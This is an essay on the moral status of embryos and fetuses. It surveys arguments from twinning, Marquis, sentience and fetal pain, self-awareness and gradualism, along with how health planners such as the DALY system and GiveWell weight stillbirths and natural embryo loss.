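### Twins, and a new argument about identity

An early embryo can split into identical twins, and two embryos can apparently fuse into one. Raymond Devettere, whom Lee and George quote, argues that one of us cannot become two of us, so an embryo that can still divide is not yet one of us. According to *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation*, this problem has led some Catholic scholars and some philosophers who oppose abortion to deny that very early embryos have full moral status.

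Lee and George reply that a flatworm cut in two can become two flatworms, and nobody concludes that it wasn't a single flatworm before. They think that in most twinning the original embryo survives and a second one splits off from it. The comparison shows that something able to divide can still be one organism, but it is less helpful for deciding which twin is the original. If neither twin has a better claim to be the original, the first embryo must have died in giving rise to both. Lee and George consider this less likely but do not rule it out.

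Textbooks often say that twinning is possible until about day 14, and lawmakers have used that date to limit research on embryos. In *Twinning and Individuation*, O'Keeffe and Mendz (2025) trace the idea to a 1955 hypothesis and find no human data that support it. They describe an experiment in which researchers took a single cell from each of 28 embryos on day 3, and none of the cells produced the inner group of cells that forms the body. In another experiment, single cells from four-cell embryos did grow into tiny embryos with both inner and outer groups. A single human cell therefore seems to lose the ability to form an embryo within days. But O'Keeffe and Mendz accept that a cluster of cells might still be able to form one, so the experiments do not show when twinning stops.

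The philosopher Chunghyoung Lee has a newer argument that applies even to embryos that never split. At the 16-cell stage, about six cells end up inside and become the baby, while the other ten mostly become the placenta. Natural forces partly determine which cells go inside. Lee thinks that if six other cells had gone there, the baby would have been a different individual, since its body would have come from entirely different cells. The same fertilised egg could therefore have become either of two babies. It cannot be both, because they are different individuals, and there is no more reason to identify it with one than with the other. On this argument, it is neither, and nobody was ever a fertilised egg.

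In *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms*, Colgrove (2026) gives what he calls the first published reply to Lee. He argues that Lee confuses the embryo with one of its parts. The embryo also includes the outer cells and the surrounding membrane, or whatever does the membrane's job, and these do not change when the cells inside swap places. A simpler answer would be to deny that Lea and Mae are different people. They would have the same genes, parents and moment of conception, and many people would say that they were the same girl, grown from different cells.

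These puzzles about when a human organism begins barely affect the number of abortions that count. Two weeks after fertilisation is week four of pregnancy, about when a woman first misses a period, and nearly all induced abortions happen later than that. Lee thinks a human organism could exist from day 8. The puzzles matter much more for frozen embryos and for embryos that die naturally. Colgrove does mention one view that would greatly reduce the number of abortions that count, on which human organisms begin nine weeks after conception at the earliest. That is week 11 of pregnancy, by which time at least 79 percent of American abortions have taken place.

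### Marquis's argument from a lost future

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, argues that abortion is wrong without appealing to religion or to membership of the human species. He starts from an undisputed case, the killing of an ordinary adult, and asks what makes it wrong. The grief of friends cannot be the main reason, because it is also wrong to kill a hermit. Marquis concludes that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of the experiences, projects and enjoyments that would have made up their future. Because a typical fetus has the same kind of future, he argues, killing it is presumptively as wrong as killing an adult, and he considers its loss at least as great.

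The theory handles several cases well. It explains why killing a newborn is wrong without first showing that a newborn is a person. It would also make it wrong to kill intelligent aliens, and perhaps some animals. It is compatible with euthanasia when a patient who wants to die has nothing but pain ahead.

Marquis also considers two rival explanations of why killing is wrong. The first is that killing frustrates the victim's desire to live, which a fetus does not have. But killing a suicidal teenager who has lost that desire is still wrong. The second is that killing interrupts a life of experiences already under way. Marquis responds with the case of a patient whose recent past was a coma or constant pain. Killing the patient is wrong if good years lie ahead, but may not be if only agony lies ahead, so the past seems to make no difference.

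Adults with very severe cognitive disabilities are a more awkward case for Marquis. Many of them enjoy their lives, but he never says exactly how much a future must resemble "ours". His view does not imply that killing them is permissible, because he claims only that having such a future is sufficient to make killing wrong, not that it is necessary. He says that some people in nursing homes may have no valuable future left, but that killing them may be wrong for other reasons. He does not say what those reasons are, and which beings they cover might matter for abortion.

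The most persistent objection is that contraception also prevents a valuable future. Marquis replies that contraception has no victim. He argues that it would be arbitrary to say that the sperm loses the future rather than the egg, or the reverse. If each loses a future, two futures are lost instead of one. And before fertilisation there is no actual combination of sperm and egg, only millions of possible ones. Alastair Norcross, in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (1990), concentrates on the combination, which he considers the most promising candidate for a victim.

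In fertility medicine, for example, a technician can pick out one sperm and hold it in a needle beside one egg. If the technician stops there, it is clear which sperm and egg would have combined, yet almost nobody thinks that anyone has died. Marquis could answer that the sperm and egg are still two things, and that neither would live to enjoy the future. That is a good answer, but it requires the embryo to be the same individual as the later child, and Chunghyoung Lee denies that the fertilised egg is.

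Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, sets out a version of this problem that also applies later in pregnancy. Psychological theories of identity hold that a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. On these theories, the child's future does not belong to the early fetus because no such chain connects them. Animalists reply that people are living organisms, and that the organism in the womb is the same one that later goes to school. In the PhilPapers survey, 44 percent of philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19 percent a biological one, so the objection has wide support but is far from consensus. Another reply accepts that the fetus is the later child but gives its loss less weight because its psychological links to that future are so weak.

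### Status from the ability to feel

The argument that an early embryo has no interests bases moral status on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. By this standard, newborns and adults with severe cognitive disabilities have moral status because they can feel, but sperm, eggs and frozen embryos do not.

Marquis offers a counterexample to the sentience view. If an accident left someone completely unconscious for a month, after which he would recover, killing him during that month would obviously wrong him, even though he would feel nothing. Defenders of the sentience view can reply that he has already had a mental life and still has the brain that produced it, while an early embryo has neither. But to explain why the interruption does not matter, they have to say that an earlier mental life can give someone a claim on later years. Marquis thinks the person's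 future is enough to explain why killing him is wrong.

A second difficulty is that chickens can suffer. If sentience gave every being full status, killing chickens would far outrank any other harm in this comparison. Most defenders say instead that sentience gives a being some status, and that the amount depends on how rich its mental life is. But then a fetus that has just begun to feel, or even a newborn, might count for no more than a chicken.

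### When a fetus could feel pain

For anyone who thinks moral status requires sentience, the number of abortions that count depends on when sentience begins. Researchers have studied pain more than other early experiences. They distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, which can happen without awareness. A sleeping adult may pull a hand away from a pin without feeling it.

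Nociception clearly begins before birth. *Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026) describes how doctors in the 1990s who had to put a needle into a fetus compared two sites. Stress hormones rose within minutes when the needle passed through tissue with nerves to reach a vein inside the liver, but not when it went into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, a site with no nerves. A later trial found that giving the fetus a painkiller reduced the response. Such reactions occur from at least 18 to 20 weeks. Hormones can rise without pain, though, and Dominsky and Solt conclude that no gestational age has been shown to mark the start of conscious pain.

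The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reviewed the evidence in 2022 and considered pain before 28 weeks unlikely. Part of its case comes from studies of premature babies, which the neuroscientist Fitzgerald (2024) describes in *RCOG update on fetal awareness*. The studies compared the babies' reactions to a heel prick for a blood test and to a light touch on the heel. Until about 33 weeks, their facial expressions and movements were the same in both cases. Among babies born before 28 weeks, a nappy change had a greater effect than the prick.

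These studies are good evidence that grimacing does not prove pain, but weaker evidence that pain is absent. A very immature baby might feel the prick but lack the muscle control to show it. Thill (2023), in *The fetal pain paradox*, notes that doctors treat premature babies as able to feel pain at ages when some medical bodies say a fetus cannot. This inconsistency does not show which practice rests on the right belief. Treating a baby's pain also makes sense as a precaution, and it reduces harmful stress whether or not the baby is conscious.

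Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist who supports abortion rights, was for many years a leading sceptic about fetal pain. In 2020 he and John Bockmann, who opposes abortion, argued that pain might be possible as early as 12 weeks. They meant a raw sensation, without the reflection that can accompany pain in adults. The usual argument against early pain is that pain requires the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which receives its main sensory connections from about 24 weeks. Derbyshire and Bockmann cited a patient who still felt pain despite extensive damage to the relevant parts of the cortex. They also pointed to the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, which receives its first connections from about 12 weeks. In young ferrets, the subplate responds to sounds in an orderly pattern.

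Fitzgerald instead interprets those early connections as helping to build the brain rather than carrying sensations. The ferret study concerned hearing, and an orderly response to sound does not show that a human fetus can feel pain. In *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?* (2026), Derbyshire gives a later age, saying that the possibility of fetal pain is hard to dismiss from about 18 weeks and that the uncertainty may never disappear.

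| Suggested earliest age for pain | Source | Share of US abortions at that age or later |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 weeks | Derbyshire and Bockmann, 2020 | More than 7% |
| About 18 weeks | Derbyshire | Between 1% and 7% |
| After 24 to 25 weeks | American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | Less than 1% |
| 28 weeks | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, 2022 | Less than 1% |

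In the United States, 7 percent of abortions take place at 14 weeks or later, and about 1 percent at 21 weeks or later. In 2025, those shares would have meant roughly 79,000 and 11,000 abortions.

Knowing for certain whether a fetus feels pain would not settle how bad its death is. If pain were the only harm to the fetus, a reliable painkiller would prevent that harm and the abortion could go ahead. Derbyshire and Bockmann disagree about abortion, but both think doctors and women should consider pain relief in later abortions.

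### Self-awareness and the newborn

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley argued that a being has a right to life only if it has a concept of itself as something that continues through time, because only then can it want to go on living. Mary Anne Warren (1973) listed consciousness, reasoning, self-directed activity, communication and self-awareness as marks of a person, and thought that a being with none of them could not be a person. Peter Singer similarly argued that killing a self-aware being is especially bad because it defeats that being's plans for the future.

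On any of these views, abortion wrongs no person at any stage. But newborns are not self-aware either, and Tooley accepted that they have no right to life. Singer has argued that killing a newborn is not equivalent to killing a person, although there are usually strong reasons against it. Most readers see this as a reason to reject the theory.

To avoid the conclusion that killing newborns is permissible, Warren argued that it is wrong because other people want to care for them and, after birth, can do so without using anyone's body against her will. Her argument gives the law a reason to treat birth as important, but it makes the wrongness of the killing depend on what other people want. If nobody wanted a particular baby, her reason would no longer apply, yet most people would still believe that no one may kill the baby.

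Some adults with profound cognitive disabilities may never have had a concept of themselves as continuing through time. If a right to life requires that concept, these adults would lack the right to life that other adults have. They do have interests in comfort, pleasure and company, and defenders of the requirement can say that those interests deserve protection, but that protection would not amount to a right to life. People who are asleep or briefly unconscious are an easier case for defenders because they keep their beliefs and desires.

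Tooley also argued that the potential to become a person does not by itself give a being a claim to life. He imagined injecting a kitten with a chemical that would make it grow up with a human mind. It would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection. Tooley thought that stopping such a process before the mind had developed was no worse than failing to start it, so it would not be seriously wrong to kill an injected kitten then either. He thought an embryo was like the injected kitten.

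Marquis would say that the injected kitten already has a future like ours, so killing it is wrong. Tooley's argument depends on the principle that stopping a process is morally no different from not starting it, which many people doubt. Refusing to conceive a child and ending its life after conception prevent the same future, but the two sides dispute whether they are equally innocent.

*Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* raises an everyday objection to the idea that a person comes into existence only after birth. Many baby albums now begin with a 12-week scan, and most people would be surprised to hear that it shows someone other than the 18-year-old the child grew into. This is a fair objection to philosophers who think that a new entity replaces the infant, but it does not apply to those who say that the same human being was there all along and became a person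 later, just as they later become a teenager.

### Status that grows during pregnancy

Gradualists think development has no sharp boundary of the kind the other theories rely on. In their view, an embryo slowly acquires a human shape, a working brain and the ability to live outside the womb, and its moral claim on others grows stronger as it does. Many people already react this way, mourning a very early miscarriage as a loss of hope but a stillbirth as the death of a child. Laws that permit abortion freely at first and restrict it later are consistent with this view.

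Twinning and contraception pose little problem for gradualists, who can give sperm and eggs no status and a four-day embryo very little. Newborns are a harder case because mental development continues for years after birth. If status rises with mental development, a five-year-old matters more than a baby, and a gifted adult matters more than one with a severe cognitive disability. Gradualists usually answer that status rises only up to a threshold, and that everyone above it is equal. They then have to explain why the threshold is at, say, birth rather than 30 weeks or age two. They could plausibly set it at some level of mental life, but that level must be low enough to include every adult they want to protect.

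The way moral status rises during pregnancy can matter as much as whether it rises at all. Suppose a gradualist assigns a moral weight that rises evenly from 0 at fertilisation to 1 at birth, 38 weeks later. At eight weeks of pregnancy, an embryo is six weeks past fertilisation, so its weight is 6/38, or about 0.16. A fetus at 24 weeks has a weight of 22/38, or about 0.58. If the gradualist squares these fractions, so that most of the increase comes late, the weights become about 0.02 and 0.34.

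Both rules can be applied to the 1,126,000 American abortions of 2025 if we roughly assume that the 40 percent by six weeks take place at five weeks, the 53 percent from seven to 13 weeks at nine weeks, and the 7 percent after that at 17 weeks. Equal steps give an average weight of 0.157, so the total counts for as much as the deaths of about 177,000 newborns. Squared weights give an average of 0.031 and a total of about 35,000. Two gradualists could therefore agree that status grows from nothing to full over the same period, yet reach estimates of the size of the problem that differ fivefold.

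### The burning clinic

In one thought experiment, a fertility clinic is on fire and a rescuer can save only a five-year-old girl or a container of 1,000 frozen embryos. Nearly everyone says the rescuer should save the girl. Critics of the view that embryos have full moral status from conception, among them the political philosopher Michael Sandel, have used cases of this kind to argue that hardly anyone really believes an embryo is the equal of a child.

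George and Tollefsen reply that choosing to rescue a girl rather than embryos does not settle who has moral status. People have other reasons to save the girl, since she would feel terror and pain and her family would lose a child they know. A father may save his own daughter before three strangers' children, and most people would save one 20-year-old before one 90-year-old, without thinking that those left behind have lower status. Choosing the girl also does not give anyone permission to kill the embryos, just as a rescuer who leaves three children behind has no right to use them in experiments.

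The reply succeeds on the question of killing, because the right not to be killed is different from a claim to be rescued first. But a donor or a health ministry deciding which deaths to prevent is in much the same position as the rescuer. The rescue case is therefore more relevant to setting priorities than to whether abortion is permissible.

Practical differences only partly explain why most people would save the girl rather than the container of 1,000 frozen embryos. Many frozen embryos will never reach a womb, and many of those that do will die. But if one in ten were transferred and one in four of those survived to birth, saving the container would still lead to 25 births, while saving the girl would save one life. Most people would save a 20-year-old before one 90-year-old, but not before 1,000 of them. And if the girl were unconscious and had no family, most would probably still save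 her.

This is evidence that people give a frozen embryo much less weight than a child, though their intuition could be wrong, as intuitions about distant strangers often are. Taken literally, a preference for saving one girl over 1,000 embryos gives each embryo less than a thousandth of her weight. If every aborted embryo and fetus had that weight, American abortions in 2025 would count for less than the deaths of 1,126 children. But most aborted embryos and fetuses are more developed than frozen embryos, so a gradualist would give them more weight.

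Marquis can partly avoid the case. He allowed an exception for abortions so early that the fetus is "not yet definitely an individual", and this exception may cover frozen embryos. If it does not, and each embryo has a future like ours, he would have to explain why losing one future should matter more than losing many.

The clinic case can also be a problem for people who give embryos no moral status. If the rescuer had to choose between the embryos and the clinic's cat, instead of the girl, the sentience view implies that the rescuer should save the cat, because a cat can suffer and an embryo cannot. The exception would be if the hopes of the people who wanted children from the embryos gave the rescuer a reason to do otherwise. Many supporters of abortion rights would accept that. Others would feel that 1,000 human embryos have some moral weight of their own, which is consistent with gradualism.

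### Weights, and what facts could change

Philosophers seldom give numbers, so the weights below are numerical interpretations of their views, with an ordinary child's death set at 1. The weights exclude the woman's interests and any grief the death causes.

| View | 8-week embryo | 24-week fetus | Newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full status from conception | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A future like ours (Marquis) | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
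| Sentience | 0 | 0 if it cannot yet feel, otherwise more than 0 | More than 0, up to 1 |
| Self-awareness | 0 | 0 as a person, but any pain counts | Less than 1 in itself; Warren adds other people's wish to care for it |
| Growing status | About 0.02 to 0.16 in the example above | About 0.34 to 0.58 | 1 |

Embryologists could find out when twinning stops, and better measurements of the fetal brain could narrow the range of ages when experience might begin. Either result would change some people's answers. Neither could settle whether being a human organism is enough for full moral status, whether a future matters to a being that cannot yet care about it, or why a newborn has a right to life. Even if researchers proved that every fetus can feel pain from 14 weeks, someone who thinks moral status requires sentience would count only about 79,000 of the 1,126,000 American abortions in 2025,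 while George would still count all of them and Tooley none.

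## How health planners put a number on deaths before birth

Health ministries and aid donors have to choose between programmes that prevent deaths at different ages, even though philosophers still disagree about moral status. Most of them use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts deaths before birth as zero.

One DALY is a year of healthy life lost. Someone who dies loses all the years they could have expected to live, and someone who is ill loses part of each year, depending on the illness's severity. The Global Burden of Disease study, run from the University of Washington, adds up these losses by disease, age and country. A health ministry can then work out what it costs to prevent one DALY by vaccinating people or treating high blood pressure, and fund the cheaper programme first.

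Counts of the burden of disease start at live birth. In *Valuing Stillbirths* (2015), Phillips and Millum imagine two identical fetuses 36 weeks after fertilisation. One dies during labour and adds nothing to the burden of disease. The other dies five minutes after birth, from injuries suffered during labour, and adds 86 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the most any one death can add. Dandona and Solberg give a starker comparison in *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life and not a baby born without life* (2023). A baby born at 24 weeks who dies at once counts for about 86 DALYs, while a fetus that dies in the womb at 40 weeks counts for none.

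Stillbirths are nearly as common as newborn deaths. *Global, regional, and national stillbirths at 20 weeks’ gestation or longer* (2024) estimates that in 2021 there were 2.11 million stillbirths from 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.19 million deaths in the first 28 days after birth. The stillbirths count as zero DALYs, while the newborn deaths, at 86 DALYs each, add up to about 188 million.

The rule does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study, which includes *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), came out in October 2025. Later that month, Leisher (2025) wrote in *Stillbirths must be part of the conversation on newborn health* that counts of deaths under age five still typically leave out stillborn babies, who would make up 26 percent of the total. The counting of stillbirths has improved. The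 2024 estimates include stillbirths from 20 weeks of pregnancy for the first time and total 3.04 million, but a count of deaths does not measure the years of life lost to each one.

Some researchers ignore the rule. *The burden of disease profile of residents of Nairobi's slums* gives a stillbirth the same weight as a death at age zero. A Chinese study, *Evaluating the progress to eliminate mother-to-child transmission (MTCT) of syphilis*, assigns 86.01 lost years to each newborn death, stillbirth and miscarriage.

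### What the zero does to a budget

Syphilis in pregnancy often kills the fetus, and penicillin cures it cheaply. Between 1997 and 1999, clinics in Mwanza, Tanzania, tested pregnant women for syphilis and treated those who had it. Phillips and Millum take the costs from a 2003 evaluation by Terris-Prestholt and colleagues. The programme cost $92.56 per DALY averted when the only benefit counted was fewer underweight babies, and $8.88 when prevented stillbirths were counted too.

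The programme spent about $318 for each stillbirth it prevented. The evaluators credited each one with 32.4 DALYs instead of 86, because they gave less weight to years far in the future and to years at certain ages. Dividing $318 by 32.4 gives just under $10 per DALY, and including the gains from fewer underweight babies lowers this to $8.88. Screening looks much worse than childhood vaccination at the higher price but can compete with it at the lower price.

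Counting a stillbirth as even a fraction of a newborn's death would lower the cost per DALY. On the same figures, a weight of 10 percent would bring it down to about $48, and a weight of 40 percent to about $19.

Food supplements for undernourished pregnant women show a smaller effect. Phillips and Millum roughly estimate that treating 1,000 women would prevent about 216 DALYs through healthier birthweights and another 297 through fewer stillbirths.

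Counting stillbirths as zero DALYs can even make a successful treatment look harmful. Suppose doctors save a fetus that would have died in labour, but the baby dies a week later. The parents have had a week with their child, but the total rises by 86 DALYs because the death now counts.

### Does anything important happen at birth?

Those who count zero DALYs for a death before birth can say that DALYs measure the health of a population, which a fetus has not yet joined. Phillips and Millum accept this when DALYs are used only to describe a population. But a ministry that uses DALYs to decide what to fund needs a measure of everything relevant to the decision, and the death of a fetus an hour before birth seems as relevant as the death of a baby an hour after.

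They also doubt that any morally important trait arrives at birth. The ability to feel probably begins earlier, and even the simplest self-awareness appears no earlier than about two months after birth. Since some babies are born at 26 weeks and others at 41, a trait that depends on the brain's age can't begin at birth for all of them. Warren's argument about birth might justify extra protection against killing, but it does not show that a fatal infection harms a newborn but not a fetus.

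These arguments are convincing against counting one death as 86 and the other as zero. They do not show that both should count as 86, because the deaths could be alike and both count for less than the 86 in the DALY tables. To decide how much they should count, planners need a theory of how bad death is for the one who dies.

### Life-years lost and time-relative interests

The theory behind DALYs is that death is bad because it takes away healthy years. The younger the victim, the greater the loss, so the worst time to die is immediately after birth. But the theory gives no reason to start counting at birth. A fetus one month before birth has the same years ahead of it, and so does an embryo if it is the same individual as the later child. This is close to Marquis's argument about a valuable future. Planners who apply the theory to infants but not to fetuses have added a restriction that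 isn't part of the theory.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan proposed a different theory in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks that what matters is the victim's time-relative interest in going on living, meaning the victim's stake in the future at the moment of death. That stake is smaller if the victim's psychological links to the future are weak. The links include memories, beliefs, intentions, character and awareness of oneself. In simplified form:

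**badness of a death = good years lost × strength of the links to those years**

Suppose a newborn would have lived another 86 years but has links of only 0.1, while a 20-year-old would have lived another 66 years and has full links of 1. Multiplying years by link strength gives a loss of 8.6 for the newborn and 66 for the 20-year-old. These strengths are invented, but they show how the theory can reverse the DALY ranking, in which the newborn loses more. Under this theory, an embryo without a mind has no links, so its death is no loss to it, even if it is the same individual as the later child.

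Many people find it hard to believe that a baby's death is so much less bad than a young adult's. McMahan's defenders can answer that the parents' grief is a separate harm, which the formula leaves out. An injury before birth that causes pain at age 30 poses a harder problem. The 30-year-old has a full interest in avoiding that pain, so the theory cannot discount it much. Under the theory, a drug that injures a fetus who survives could therefore do more harm than a drug that kills it, although most parents would much rather have the injured child.

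Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death* (2019), agrees that the loss grows as a child develops, but argues that nobody can derive exact weights from McMahan's theory. For example, the theory doesn't specify which kind of self-awareness matters. Children recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, show embarrassment by two, and by three may understand that photographs show them at different times. No one has worked out, either, how much weight self-awareness should have relative to memory or the bare ability to feel.

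McMahan also thinks that older people lose more because their lives have a more developed story and they have invested more in their futures. Millum replies that someone who loses money on the stock market is not worse off than someone who never had any to invest. He warns academics against assuming that death is worst for people with long-term projects like their own. Millum tentatively proposes that the weight of each lost year should rise from zero at 28 weeks of pregnancy and come close to its maximum by 18 to 24 months of age. It would reach the maximum by age five, when a child already has memories, lasting relationships and some understanding of the future.

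### A formula for a loss that grows

Jamison and colleagues had already turned a similar idea into a formula in *Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth* (2006), a chapter in a World Bank book. They multiply the years lost by a weight, f, that depends on age. With t as age in years, negative before birth, the weight is:

**From 13 weeks before birth until birth: f(t) = f₀ × (4t + 1)^(1/(1−g))**

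**From birth until age T: f(t) = 1 − (1 − f₀) × ((T − t)/T)^(1/(1−b))**

Here f₀ is the weight at birth, T is the age at which the weight reaches 1, and g and b set how sharply the two parts curve. Jamison and colleagues chose f₀ = 0.3, T = 5, g = 0.4 and b = 0.7, which makes the two exponents about 1.67 and 3.33.

For a stillbirth one month before the expected birth, t is −1/12, so 4t + 1 is two-thirds. Raising that to the power of 1.67 gives about 0.51, and multiplying by 0.3 gives a weight of about 0.15.

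| Time of death | Weight of each lost year |
|---|---|
| 13 weeks before birth | 0 |
| One month before birth | 0.15 |
| At birth | 0.30 |
| Age one | 0.67 |
| Age five or later | 1 |

The chapter discounts future years by 3 percent a year, so an ordinary death at birth counts as a loss of a little over 30 years instead of 86. The model reduces that loss to about nine years, and to between four and five for the stillbirth.

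The model adds stillbirths to the total but also gives less weight to deaths after birth, so young children account for a smaller share of the burden of disease. In low- and middle-income countries, the share due to heart and circulatory disease rises from 12.9 to 14.2 percent. A planner who adopted the model to help babies could therefore end up spending more on adults.

The evidence for the chosen numbers is thin. A weight of 0.3 at birth makes a death at age 20 a little over three times as bad as a newborn's. In 1985, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine judged it about twice as bad, while preliminary studies by one of the chapter's authors suggested three or four times. Jamison and colleagues concede that no defensible estimate exists. They also tried two other sets of values, which would give the stillbirth in the example a weight of 0.11 or 0.28. But all three sets make the stillbirth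 between 44 and 56 percent as bad as a death at birth, so the choice of values affects the comparison with a newborn much less than the comparison with an adult.

### Why Phillips and Millum leave out abortions

Phillips and Millum propose a similar curve but don't specify its exact shape. The weight starts at zero at 28 weeks, when they think a fetus may be able to feel pain, rises slowly and then faster, and equals a newborn's at birth. They argue against setting an earlier start as a precaution, because money spent on preventing stillbirths can't be spent on other patients. Their curve gives no weight to the 926,000 fetal deaths that occurred between 20 and 28 weeks in 2021, or to earlier miscarriages.

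Phillips and Millum also exclude voluntary abortions at every stage, although they accept that an aborted fetus loses about as much as a stillborn fetus of the same age. They argue on policy grounds that a measure for setting priorities should include only outcomes that planners want to prevent, and planners disagree about abortion. Leaving it out gives both sides a measure they can prefer to the present one. Phillips and Millum add that programmes against stillbirth usually improve women's health too, and that counting a fetal death as a loss does not make abortion impermissible.

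A deeper reason for the exclusion would be hard to find within the DALY system. Intent to cause the death can't be enough, because burden-of-disease figures include murders and suicides. The woman's wish not to be pregnant can't be enough either, because DALYs measure what the victim loses and ignore other people's wishes and grief.

Opponents of abortion can fairly object that whether abortions are worth preventing is the point in dispute, so a table of DALYs that omits them is not evidence that they do little harm. Supporters of abortion rights can answer that including abortions would also take a side, because a ministry would have to record a loss for every abortion in its hospitals, even where women have a legal right to one.

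The effect of the exclusion depends on the theory. It matters very little on Phillips and Millum's curve, because less than 1 percent of American abortions take place at 28 weeks or later, and one at 30 weeks would count for less than a sixth of a newborn's death. But if planners extended the life-years theory back to conception, the 1,126,000 American abortions in 2025 would come to about 97 million DALYs, without adjusting for pregnancies that would have miscarried. That is more than half the DALYs from all newborn deaths in the world.

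### GiveWell's weights

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has to compare saving lives with raising incomes. DALYs cannot make that comparison, so it uses a different unit, the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) values preventing a newborn's death at 84 units, a five-year-old's at 134 and a forty-year-old's at 86. Its curve peaks in childhood, whereas the DALY curve peaks at birth and McMahan's peaks in adolescence or early adulthood.

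The weights combine several sources. In early 2019, GiveWell was using weights its staff had chosen, 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. The research organisation IDinsight then surveyed about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell responded by setting both weights at 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and used their answers to distinguish more finely between ages.

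GiveWell (2020), which lists that year's weights, values preventing a stillbirth one month before birth at 33.4. The newborn weight was already 84 then, so the two figures can be compared. But the stillbirth weight comes entirely from the donors' answers, because no other source provided one. The vast majority of those donors were men, and too few women answered for GiveWell to tell whether women would have chosen differently. The African survey did not ask about newborns either, so the people whose children are most at risk had no direct say in how a stillbirth compares with a newborn's death.

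GiveWell is dissatisfied with its approach, which it describes as "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments" without a clear rationale. It said in 2020 that it was least certain about stillbirths and deaths at very young ages. According to its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025), GiveWell has paid IDinsight to review newer research and test better ways of asking people in poor countries about such trade-offs.

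### A thousand stillbirths under each scheme

If 1,000 fetuses die one month before birth, the schemes equate their deaths with very different numbers of newborn deaths.

| Scheme | One stillbirth | One newborn death | Newborn deaths equal to 1,000 stillbirths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease | 0 | 86 DALYs | 0 |
| GiveWell | 33.4 units | 84 units | About 400 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Weight of 0.15 | Weight of 0.30 | About 510 |
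| Phillips and Millum | No exact figure | No exact figure | Fewer than 640 |
| Chinese syphilis study | 86 years | 86 years | 1,000 |

One month before birth, a fetus is 64 percent of the way from 28 weeks to 40. Most of the increase in Phillips and Millum's curve comes later, so the weight they give that fetus must be below 64 percent of a newborn's.

Suppose a donor could prevent either these 1,000 stillbirths or 450 newborn deaths for the same money. Preventing the newborn deaths counts for more under GiveWell's weights and standard DALYs, while preventing the stillbirths counts for more under the Jamison model and the Chinese method. Under Phillips and Millum's proposal, either could count for more, depending on how steeply the curve rises.

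Health planners cannot apply the weights for late stillbirths directly to abortion, because most American abortions take place at nine weeks of pregnancy or earlier. For an embryo at that stage, the Jamison model and Phillips and Millum's proposal give a weight of zero, while the Chinese study's method for miscarriages would give the full 86 years.

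## What natural embryo loss shows about the value of embryos

Natural embryo loss is the death of embryos without human intervention, often before a woman notices that she is pregnant. Even on a low estimate, these deaths outnumber deaths in the first 28 days after birth by 40 to one. If health planners counted the full 86 years of life as lost for each embryo, natural embryo loss would dominate their tables. In *The scourge*, Toby Ord (2008) used these deaths to argue that embryos cannot have full moral status.

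Ord imagines a new disease that kills most of humanity, mainly the young. Society would have to put other projects on hold to fight it. Ord points out that, for anyone who counts embryos as people, natural embryo loss is already such a disease. If 63 percent of embryos die before birth, average life expectancy from conception in rich countries is about 29 years instead of 78.

The argument has two premises:

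1. If embryos have full moral status, natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time, and people must do almost everything they can to prevent it.
2. Natural embryo loss is not a problem of that kind.

It follows that embryos do not have full moral status. The numbers support the first premise, but the second relies on readers finding it absurd that miscarriage research should come before work on cancer, war and poverty.

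Ord's argument is about priorities and doesn't depend on anyone being a hypocrite. A blogger who writes as Cold Button Issues read it as saying that embryos don't matter because people who claim to value them do nothing about miscarriage. The blogger objected that, by the same logic, foreigners don't matter either, since most people who call all lives equal give little to the global poor. A reader replied that people's behaviour is irrelevant, because Ord's readers could still think the Catholic Church was making a mistake if it devoted itself entirely to preventing embryo loss.

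Ord is partly responsible for the confusion, because he remarked that the lack of curiosity about these deaths suggests few people really believe embryos have full moral status from conception. Later critics put more weight on this inconsistency. Berg (2017), in *Abortion and Miscarriage*, argues that people who believe in personhood from conception should either change their political and medical priorities or give up the belief. William Simkulet, in *Cursed lamp*, goes further and accuses them of behaving monstrously when they oppose abortion but ignore miscarriage.

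### How many embryos die

Jarvis (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* and concluded that 40 to 60 percent of embryos die between fertilisation and birth. The example in the last column uses rates within Jarvis's ranges.

| Stage | Share of embryos reaching this stage that die in it | Example: deaths among 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation to implantation in the womb | 10–40% | 25 |
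| Implantation to recognised pregnancy | 10–25% | 15 |
| Recognised pregnancy to birth | 10–20% | 10 |

The first range is so wide because pregnancy tests detect a hormone, hCG, that rises only when the embryo implants, six or seven days after fertilisation. A negative test can mean that the couple had sex on the wrong days, that the sperm failed to fertilise the egg, or that an embryo formed and died. In one large study, normally fertile women had a positive test in 46 percent of their cycles. Embryos were therefore lost before implantation in at most the other 54 percent, and only if every cycle had produced an embryo.

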